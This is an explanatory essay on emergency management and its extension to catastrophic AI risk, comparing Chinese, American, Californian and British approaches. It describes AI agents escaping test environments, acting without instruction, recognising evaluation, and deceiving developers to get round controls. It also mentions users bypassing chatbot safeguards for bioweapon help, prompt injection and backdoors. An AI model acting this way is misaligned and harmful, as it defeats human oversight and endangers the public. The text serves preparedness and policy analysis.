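# Emergency management for catastrophic technological risk: prevention, warning, response and recovery

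## What emergency management is and how it came to cover technology

Emergency management is the organised work of preventing disasters, preparing for them, responding when they strike and recovering afterwards. Governments do most of it, through fire services, health departments, local civil protection offices and national bodies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the United States and China's Ministry of Emergency Management. Hospitals, insurers, volunteers and the operators of dangerous plants do much of the rest. The field developed to deal with floods, storms, earthquakes and the threat of air attack. From the 1970s it expanded to cover chemical and nuclear accidents, and since about 2024 researchers and governments have been extending it to artificial intelligence (AI).

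### The basic vocabulary

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage or social disruption. This includes leaking chemical tanks as well as typhoons. Exposure means the people, buildings and production that a hazard can reach. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic or environmental conditions that make them easier to harm. When a river floods, the high water is the hazard and the houses on the flood plain are exposed. A single-storey house with a bedridden tenant is more vulnerable than the block of flats next door.

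UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) describes disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which analysts normally express as the probability of a given loss over a given period. A simple version multiplies the three. Suppose a flood with a 1 per cent chance in any year would reach 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each and destroy 30 per cent of their value. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $200,000 × 0.30, or $600,000 a year. A levee that halves the chance of flooding would halve that figure, and so would moving 500 of the houses out of the flood's reach. Raising the floors so that the same flood destroys only 10 per cent of the value would cut it to $200,000. The calculation is crude because it leaves out deaths and makes a rare catastrophe look the same as many small losses. But it explains why emergency managers care so much about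 land use and building codes, which can reduce losses without changing the hazard.

The usual reference for the meaning of "disaster" is UNDRR's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* (2017), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 February 2017. It defines a disaster as a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or society, at any scale, that occurs when a hazardous event combines with exposure, vulnerability and limited capacity to cope, and leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* adds that disasters are "not natural" because they result from human choices about where and how to live.

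"Emergency" is a broader term than "disaster". The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), China's Emergency Response Law, applies the term to an event that breaks out suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. The event need not have caused harm yet, so a gas leak that a crew seals within the hour is an emergency even though it never becomes a disaster.

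### One flood through four phases

The standard American scheme divides the work into mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. An imagined river town shows what falls under each.

When a town bans new houses on its lowest ground, raises its levee and urges owners to buy flood insurance years before a flood, American emergency managers call all of this mitigation. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, a teaching handout, uses the word for any activity that prevents an emergency, makes it less likely or reduces its damage. Other writers use prevention for making a harmful event less likely and mitigation for making it less damaging. The distinction is useful for technology because, unlike rain, a technological hazard can be prevented, for example by a company deciding not to build a plant.

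Preparedness means planning for the flood that may come anyway. The town writes an evacuation plan, stocks food and water, decides who may order people out of their homes, and rehearses.

When the forecast worsens, someone has to warn the residents. China's general emergency plan, the *国家突发事件总体应急预案* issued by the CPC Central Committee and State Council in February 2025, grades warnings in four colours from blue (lowest) to red (highest). It prescribes gongs, whistles and knocking on doors for people a text message will not reach, such as the old, the sick, those in remote villages and anyone asleep at night.

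In a flood, response begins when a levee fails or when the authorities judge that it will. Crews search for the missing, doctors treat the injured, and the town opens shelters. Governments scale this effort to the damage. In July 2024, China's Shaanxi Province raised its emergency response directly from Level IV to Level I, the highest of the country's four levels, after rain-triggered disasters had killed at least 20 people, according to CGTN's *Top-level emergency response activated for disaster relief in NW China* (2024).

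Recovery covers what people are owed once the danger has passed, and it can last for years. The CPC Central Committee and State Council define it to include relief payments, resettlement, insurance claims, psychological and legal help, and compensation for property that the authorities requisitioned. For the most serious events, they also require an inquiry into causes and responsibility, and its conclusions are the basis for damages and rebuilding. If a flooded town rebuilds on higher ground, its recovery is also mitigation for the next flood, which is why textbooks draw the phases of emergency management as a circle.

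In practice the phases overlap, and countries divide them differently. FEMA now teaches five areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery) and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training, equipping, exercising and correcting. China's law has four phases, but it differs from the American four by combining prevention with preparedness and making monitoring and early warning a separate phase. Its other two phases are response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

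### Where the phases came from

The American system grew out of a complaint that responsibility for emergencies was split among too many federal agencies. In the 1970s the Defense Department ran civil defence, which meant protecting the population against nuclear attack. The Department of Housing and Urban Development handled disaster relief, and the General Services Administration planned for wartime mobilisation. According to FEMA's history, more than 100 federal agencies had some part in disasters, hazards and emergencies, and a governor whose state had flooded could have to apply to several of them at once.

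The National Governors' Association studied the problem in 1978 and published *Comprehensive Emergency Management: A Governor's Guide* in 1979. TechTarget, a trade publisher, credits the guide with coining the four phases. In the guide, "comprehensive" meant that a state should manage every phase of an emergency and every kind of hazard, from nuclear attack to drought, in partnership with federal and local government. The idea was circulating among state officials. That August, The Council of State Governments (1979) published a report on natural hazards that included a section on a comprehensive approach.

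President Jimmy Carter had meanwhile proposed merging the main federal emergency agencies, and FEMA began work on 1 April 1979. Four days earlier, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down. By the end of the year Carter had given FEMA the lead in emergency planning around nuclear plants, so an agency formed largely from civil defence and flood relief had to deal with technological accidents almost from the start.

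### One system for many hazards

The all-hazards approach, which the governors' guide helped make standard, means building general capacities that serve many kinds of emergency and adding annexes for the needs specific to each. One basic plan can cover much of the work because physically different emergencies create many of the same tasks. A hurricane, a refinery fire and an epidemic all require someone to warn the public, take command, move people, treat casualties and keep the telephones working. Disaster sociologists call these response-generated demands because they arise from the effort of responding. Agent-generated demands, which the annexes cover, arise from the particular hazard, such as the need for sandbags in a flood or decontamination after a chemical spill.

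Using one team for many hazards also makes it easier to keep that team funded and trained. A town may have one large chemical release in a century. A team that prepared only for that would lose its budget and skills long before it happened, whereas a team that handles storms every winter stays in practice. When a hazard arises that no plan covers, a government has only its general capacity to rely on, which makes this approach attractive to people thinking about new technologies.

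The all-hazards approach has weak points. A general plan supplies little except a chain of command when the outcome depends on specialist knowledge. Attention to one hazard can also lead to neglect of the others. Congress put FEMA inside the new Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, and when Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed New Orleans in 2005, many critics blamed the focus on terrorism. The profession has still kept the all-hazards principle. NEMA (2019), the association of US state emergency directors, describes its vision as leadership in "all-hazards emergency management". China has a similar arrangement, with a general plan above special plans for particular hazards and departmental plans for each ministry. An older edition of its national disaster relief plan, *国家自然灾害救助应急预案*, lets officials apply it by analogy to other kinds of emergency.

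Technology entered the system mostly through accidents.

| Accident | What happened | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso, Italy, 1976 | A chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin | European directive on major industrial accidents, 1982 |
| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | A reactor core partly melted | US emergency planning rules for nuclear plants, 1980 |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | A pesticide plant leaked toxic gas and killed thousands | US law on chemical emergency planning and the public's right to know, 1986 |
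| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | A reactor exploded and burned | International conventions on notification and assistance, 1986 |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | A new coronavirus spread from southern China across several continents | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005; China's system of emergency plans |

The rules came between five months (Chernobyl) and six years (Seveso) after the accident, and in every row the drafters had a real accident to work from. SARS reshaped China's whole national emergency system. An official commentary from Shenzhen, *《应急预案数字化指南》解读*, traces the country's drive to write emergency plans at every level of government to a decision the central leadership made after the epidemic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the resulting framework of emergency plans, institutions, operating mechanisms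 and law, which officials call "One Plan, Three Systems".

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, imposes duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, meaning "at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars" of damage. They say this definition is consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's national disaster relief plan.

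The Chinese plan fits less closely than that. It activates the national government's highest level of relief when one disaster leaves 200 or more people dead or missing in a single province. Lower levels of government set lower thresholds. Baotou Municipal Government's *自然灾害救助响应启动条件*, which lists the relief triggers for a city in Inner Mongolia, starts Level I at 20 deaths, 100,000 people moved or in need of emergency aid, or 10,000 rooms collapsed or badly damaged. This is reasonable because a loss that overwhelms a city may be well within a national government's means, but it means that the scale of disaster "Level I" refers to depends on which government set the threshold.

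The Californian and Chinese numbers are also used differently. SB 53 requires developers to consider the 50 casualties in advance, as a possibility to guard against, while Chinese relief officials mostly use their numbers to decide how much help to send after a disaster has begun. The Californian figure includes serious injuries and the Chinese death toll does not, so the American threshold is lower than a direct comparison suggests. Neither approach settles what to do about a very unlikely but enormous event, though the CPC Central Committee and State Council's instruction for such cases is to raise the response level decisively.

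### The three AI dangers planners name most

SB 53 lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Chinese, European and academic documents describe broadly the same dangers.

An AI model could give a would-be attacker the knowledge they lack to build a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which a company releases a model to the public, and someone defeats its safeguards and uses it to develop a biological weapon. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what a textbook or search engine already offers. Researchers call this difference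 uplift and measure it by comparing how people do on a task with and without the model.

AI models can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, which lets a few people carry out cyberattacks that once took a skilled team. The targets could include hospitals, power grids and banks. This danger has the strongest record of actual misuse. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), state-sponsored groups began using AI tools for autonomous cyber espionage in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that a Chinese government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models in 2025 and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without professional training could obtain complete attack code. Wasil and colleagues also describe the risk that the model itself could be stolen. A trained model is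 a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a foreign government that copied the file could run the model without the developer's restrictions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The term applies mainly to AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits has caused a control incident, even if someone stops it. If attempts to stop it fail, the incident is a full loss of control.

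Wasil and colleagues describe how such a failure could unfold. A company's model speeds up its AI research two- or threefold, and the next model speeds it up tenfold. Tests suggest that the new model can recognise when it is being evaluated and may soon be able to break out of the company's systems. The staff cannot tell whether its good behaviour is genuine. The company uses it for research anyway, fearing that a less careful rival will get there first, and the process runs beyond anyone's control. The scenario rests on assumptions that researchers dispute, including that AI can speed up its own development and that developers may fail to control an agent's goals. Wasil and colleagues concede that if all of their assumptions are false, some of the threats become considerably less likely. They claim only that the threats are plausible enough to plan for, the same standard cities apply to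 floods they have never experienced.

Milder failures of the same kind do not depend on such assumptions. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or core production data, and regulators restricted its use in state bodies. Zhang and colleagues treat the episode as a limited but real case of an agent acting autonomously in a way the user did not want.

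### How the idea reached AI

Wasil and colleagues published their paper for an American audience in July 2024. They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. Much of their advice would be familiar to any county emergency manager: a hotline with trained staff, written plans for particular scenarios, triggers set in advance, regular drills, and a clear division of duties among agencies. They noted that the federal National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

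Two months later, a group of scientists made a similar case to all governments. They met in Venice on 6–8 September 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins attended as governance specialists.

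IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", a scale far beyond SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It called on each state to create authorities able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and on those authorities to write a global contingency plan together. Its section "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions" proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure by developers, incident reporting, contingency plans, and tripwires, which are preset warning levels that call for action when crossed. States could enforce these measures by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. The statement was not binding and did not specify who would fund the body or where it would be based.

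Chinese officials adopted the language within months. In December 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, circulated a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The final version, from September 2025, follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law and has four grades of severity. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

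China's general plan of February 2025 mentions AI security once, as the last item in a long list of things that officials should monitor, straight after network data security. The plan's classification of emergencies lists cybersecurity and data security incidents among accidents but does not mention AI, and neither does the passage that assigns duties to ministries. Zhang and colleagues rely on this plan when they write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, but the text supports the narrower claim that China will monitor for AI emergencies. It is less clear from the plan who would take charge of one.

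In the United States, the states acted before Congress. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a frontier safety policy, which lists the precautions the company will take when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability. In February 2026, The Future Society still judged preparedness for the most severe AI risks inadequate and called for stronger institutions to detect, investigate and learn from incidents.

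The meaning of "preparedness" changed somewhat when the term was applied to AI. For FEMA, preparedness aims at effective coordination during the response, after an emergency has happened. Wasil and colleagues use the word for efforts to predict, detect or prevent AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes, and the frontier safety policies they recommend belong mainly to the prevention and monitoring phases. This emphasis is understandable if the feared event might be irreparable, but most events that would meet SB 53's definition would leave survivors, damaged systems and unpaid bills. For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest inquiries that avoid assigning blame, revised safety policies and exercises based on past incidents. They do not include relief, compensation and rebuilding, which take up most of the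 recovery chapter in China's own general plan.

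## Choosing which existing system should handle AI emergencies

Governments that plan for AI emergencies have so far given the work to existing organisations. China added AI to its general emergency plan. In the United States, federal agencies extended their guidance on computer break-ins to cover AI, and California chose the office that coordinates its response to wildfires and earthquakes. The United Kingdom has created no emergency category for AI, so each department handles the effects of AI in its own field.

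The choice matters because an organisation brings its own idea of an emergency, along with its staff, legal powers and contacts. Fire officers look for people in danger, while computer security staff look for a compromised system. A serious AI incident could need both kinds of responder. They would have to look after the people harmed, cut off access to the model, save the records and check whether other users or other copies of the model are doing the same thing.

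### China's general emergency law

Zhang and colleagues say China's "One Plan, Three Systems" framework makes responsibilities clear and mobilises resources quickly. Under the Emergency Response Law, a county government responds first to an event on its territory and passes it to a higher level of government when it cannot cope.

For AI, the main advantage is that one system covers many kinds of emergency. An AI-assisted attack might close a hospital, black out a district and start a panic on the same day, and a Chinese provincial government already has officials for each of these under one command. The law also gives governments powers that a technical agency lacks, such as requisitioning property, and these powers apply even if nobody foresaw the particular failure.

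The territorial design suits AI less well. A chatbot may have its servers in one province, its company's head office in another and its users everywhere, so no county is the obvious place to start. The general plan of February 2025 does not solve this, because it names no ministry to lead on AI.

China's standards committee TC260 issued the working instructions in a September 2025 guide. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre are both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A cyber regulator therefore does most of the detailed work, even though China is the usual example of a country that treats AI as a matter for general emergency law.

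The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). TC260 took them from GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The categories are malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, events beyond anyone's control, and everything else. The guide concentrates on three. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, such as hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and "poisoning", in which someone plants bad examples in the data a model learns from. Network attacks include tampering with the model and flooding a service with requests until it fails.

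A provider grades each incident on a four-level scale by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. In examples from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be Level 1, the most severe, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, providers must immediately report an incident at Level 3 or above to the authorities if it occurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could harm society.

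LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) translates the four stages of TC260's guide as emergency preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. During preparation, a provider forms an incident team, holds drills and builds libraries of forbidden keywords. Monitoring covers user inputs, model outputs and system traffic. Handling can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. These first three stages closely follow the Emergency Response Law, but the law ends with recovery and reconstruction, while the guide ends with a review. Digital Policy Alert's *China* summarises the guide and lists "recovery" under emergency handling, next to service testing, where it means getting the service running again. None of the four stages in that summary deals with people harmed by the incident.

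The guide has a more serious gap in what it counts as an incident. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The grading has the same gap. If a model helped one user to grow a pathogen, there would be no outage, leak or complaint, so the provider would have nothing to grade until people fell ill. Concordia AI still sees value in the guide, because the teams and reporting channels it creates could later handle worse events. That seems right, provided someone adds those events to the guide.

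The OpenClaw episode of early 2026 gives some idea of who takes charge in practice. The computer emergency response centre and the industry ministry's vulnerability database both issued warnings about the agent. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down anything abnormal. Zhang and colleagues do not mention the Ministry of Emergency Management in their account. This is weak evidence, since the agent threatened files rather than lives, but it fits the pattern of cyber and industry bodies acting first.

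Chinese regulators have since shown more interest in the severe cases. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. That month the publication also covered version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document on AI risks.

### The American cyber route

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams. The workshop slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quote the plan's example of "fly-away kits", the portable gear a team takes to a victim's site.

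NIST has published advice on handling computer incidents since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), and it finished the current edition, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Banks, hospitals and AI companies already employ people who watch for intrusions at night, copy evidence before it disappears and know whom to call at the cloud provider. With some extra training, these people could start handling AI incidents, whereas a flood officer would have to learn the basics first.

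At NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing such incidents into two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for instance by stealing a model. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, which can range from inventing facts to helping with a bioweapon. Computer security teams know a lot about attacks but much less about the second category. A model that helps with a bioweapon may be working normally as a computer system, with no intruder and no stolen data.

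NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, warns that response life cycles for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The traditional life cycle has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review.

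Workshop participants expected trouble at most of these steps, according to ExecutiveGov. Ordinary monitoring tools record network traffic and log-ins, so they can miss a change in how a model behaves. Containment normally starts with disconnecting the infected machine, but an agent that holds passwords to email, cloud storage and payment accounts may keep acting through them. Investigators like to re-run an incident to see what happened, but a model may answer the same question differently the second time. The evidence may also be spread among a model developer, a reseller and a cloud company, with no contract obliging any of them to share it. The incident may also unfold faster than people can react.

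Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in NIST's (2026) workshop programme that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who cannot see why a system acted as it did may misjudge how far the damage extends and shut down far more than they need to.

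NIST plans to revise its guidance but keep the basic approach. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. MeriTalk notes that the road map has no deadlines. AI help with a bioweapon, perhaps the gravest case in Raunak and Cihon's slides, would fall under Part B, which NIST may never write.

NIST has moved faster on a narrower problem. On 16 October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They came after a summer in which several developers said that their models had escaped from test environments, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes. NIST based the practices on its existing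 guide to computer incidents and on its own experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Law Review sets out the ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what agents can reach, build ways to stop them quickly, train staff and assess the risk before a run |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define what each agent may do, watch for departures and check that agents cannot disable the monitoring |
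| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence, shut down the activity and examine similar agents |
| Recover | 7 | Verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Reporting comes last in the table, but the agencies intend it to continue throughout an incident. "Recover" includes only one practice, on restarting agents safely, so the term means much the same here as in the TC260 guide.

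The practices apply to control incidents, which the agencies' full definition describes as events in which an AI agent breaks explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in an AI system and need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery in a way nobody approved.

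In this definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides an order in a web page and an agent obeys it (prompt injection), the agent has followed an instruction, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The same goes for a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose. The definition also excludes a model that does exactly what a malicious user asks.

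Distinguishing prompt injection from an agent's uninstructed acts makes sense because the two require different responses. After a prompt injection, responders need to find the attacker and close the opening. After an uninstructed act, they need to find out why the agent did it, and the answer may lie in its training. Raunak and Cihon also list prompt injection among attacks on AI, which ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers. However, responders may not know on the first day which kind of incident they face. If an agent has just sent money to a stranger, they need to freeze its access whether or not someone tricked it.

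In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices address the wrong audience. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the practices do tell developers to notify the organisations their agents have compromised. But they contain little guidance for the organisations notified, and he advises victims to treat the event as an ordinary break-in.

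### California's emergency office

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
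- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk

Members of the public can file reports too. Large developers send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

Cal OES is a reasonable place to send such reports. It runs a warning centre day and night, arranges help between counties and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. Its staff can contact hospitals, fire chiefs and the governor, and would probably be managing the consequences of an incident anyway. New York's RAISE Act, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly identical in text to SB 53, instead gives oversight to an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Staff there will know how to examine a company but have less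 experience with emergency work such as moving patients.

The weakness is that SB 53 makes Cal OES little more than a recipient of reports. The law gives the office no new power to have a model switched off, and the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm to have happened already, so Cal OES will often hear too late to prevent it. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that can be the police or another public safety agency, so the most urgent warnings may bypass Cal OES. SB 53 also sets up no technical team to help the agency that is told, so the 24-hour rule enables the rapid state emergency response that Zhang and colleagues describe only if that agency knows what to do with the warning.

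State law is also politically vulnerable. A December 2025 executive order challenged state regulation of AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress. Congress could pass one, and whether Cal OES kept receiving reports would then depend on what replaced the state laws.

### The British view of AI as a chronic risk

The UK's National Risk Register separates acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, society or national security over years. The 2023 edition treated AI mainly as a chronic risk that could also contribute to acute ones. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government, included AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks.

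One reason to have existing departments handle AI emergencies is that much of the harm people expect from AI is more fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, and a department already works on each of these. A separate AI emergency service would compete with those departments for staff and argue with them about jurisdiction. British ministers can also act without a special category for AI, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency by the serious damage it threatens to human welfare, the environment or national security, whatever the cause.

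Departments and local services plan for acute risks using a worst-case scenario with estimated casualties and a lead department. If AI appears only as a chronic risk, nobody has to write such a scenario for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, and no department has to rehearse it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the expertise to test frontier models. But the government set it up for research, so in an emergency it could advise a minister but could not give orders to a developer.

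### Who would own an AI-assisted outbreak

Suppose a man with some laboratory training gets round a chatbot's safeguards, and over several weeks it helps him produce and release a dangerous virus. The first sign is a cluster of pneumonia cases at two hospitals. Nobody connects them with AI until the police search his flat twelve days later and find the conversations on his laptop.

| System | Who runs the outbreak | Who deals with the model |
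|---|---|---|
| China | Health authorities, under a wider government command if it spreads | Probably the Cyberspace Administration, though the general plan does not assign the job |
| US federal government | Health agencies, with the FBI investigating the attack | No agency has a clear assignment |
| California | State and county health departments, with Cal OES coordinating | The developer, which may have to report to Cal OES |
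| United Kingdom | Health department and UK Health Security Agency, with the police investigating | No named owner, though the AI Security Institute could advise |

Health officials would rightly lead the response to the outbreak in all four places. Patients need the same beds, tests and isolation whether the virus came from someone using a chatbot or from a market, and for the first twelve days nobody would have a reason to involve an AI agency. The four responses would start to differ once the police find the laptop. Someone then has to block the method the man used, stop the developer from deleting logs, and find out whether anyone else has had the same help.

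China looks strongest at that point because the Cyberspace Administration can make a provider suspend a service, and a higher government can bring the agency together with the health authorities and the police. It is weaker earlier, because nothing in the TC260 guide prompts the provider to look for biological misuse. The provider might still have filed the man's conversations as a content incident, the category that includes the example about hacking techniques.

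In the United States, the October practices would not apply, because the man instructed the model. Raunak and Cihon's slides give almost exactly this case as an example of misuse, which leaves it to guidance that NIST has not yet committed to producing. The FBI could still approach the developer as part of a criminal investigation. That would help catch the man, but tracing other users and repairing the safeguards are separate tasks, and investigators may not want to share their evidence.

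California's SB 53 seems to be the best fit on paper because it covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it excludes information that was publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. Eight patients in hospital are also far below its threshold of 50 casualties, so a developer's lawyers could argue in good faith that there was nothing to report yet. Officials in Britain would have no such definition to meet, but they would have to think of calling the AI Security Institute themselves, without a plan that includes that step.

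Some of these assignments depend on small details of the story. If an agent under evaluation had ordered the materials on its own initiative, against its operator's rules, the American practices would apply in full, though the patients and their doctors would notice no difference. Emergency services normally respond to effects first and investigate causes later. A fire brigade, for example, sends the same engine whether arson or faulty wiring started the fire. The American definition of a control incident, however, depends on the cause, which officials often learn last.

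This is a reason to leave command with whichever agency handles the harm and give that agency an AI team to call. The team would need authority to obtain a developer's records and have access cut off, and suspicion alone should be enough to bring it in. Cyber agencies are the natural place to keep it because they already have the contacts and round-the-clock staff. The team would still be of little use during those first twelve days unless the developer noticed something or a doctor thought to ask. California is a little ahead here, since SB 53 at least gives a doctor with a suspicion somewhere to report it.

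## Deciding which emergencies to prepare for and rehearsing them

An emergency agency cannot write plans, buy equipment and train staff for every event it can imagine. Governments choose in two main ways. Some rank possible disasters by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. Others imagine a wide range of disasters, work out what the state would have to do in each, and build the abilities needed in the most cases. The choice matters a good deal for AI because specialists disagree widely about which disasters are likely.

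### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Britain has long ranked risks to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Its National Security Risk Assessment is classified, and the National Risk Register is the public version. For each risk, a department describes a reasonable worst case, which is a severe but believable version of the event. Specialists estimate how likely that version is and score the harm it would do to people, the economy and essential services. Officials then plot the risks on one chart by likelihood and impact, so a minister can see on a single page why one risk gets more money than another. The method works best for hazards with long records, such as river floods.

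AI has no such record. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose two specialists estimate the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill 50,000 people. One says 1 in 100, which gives an expected 500 deaths a year. The other says 1 in 10,000, which gives 5. The department could place the same scenario near the top or the bottom of the chart, depending on which specialist it asked.

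According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. They rely on an article from 2018 and a House of Lords report from 2021, and the Cabinet Office has since moved to a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards. Even five years can be too short. Creating a legal power to cut off a data centre and training people to use it might take three or four years, so two years' notice would be too little. Britain also tends to treat AI as a chronic risk, which has a similar effect because the chart is for acute risks.

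American agencies have had trouble ranking AI risks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure such as dams and emergency services. Sixteen considered what could go wrong, but none measured both how likely the harm was and how bad it would be, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, from December 2024. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve its guidance.

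### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Pandemic influenza was the top risk on the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people could spread without feeling ill. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (July 2024), say that planners had failed to anticipate this and that the response was ineffective as a result. This slightly overstates the failure, since some influenza preparations, such as part of the stock of protective equipment, were still useful, though the Inquiry did conclude that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

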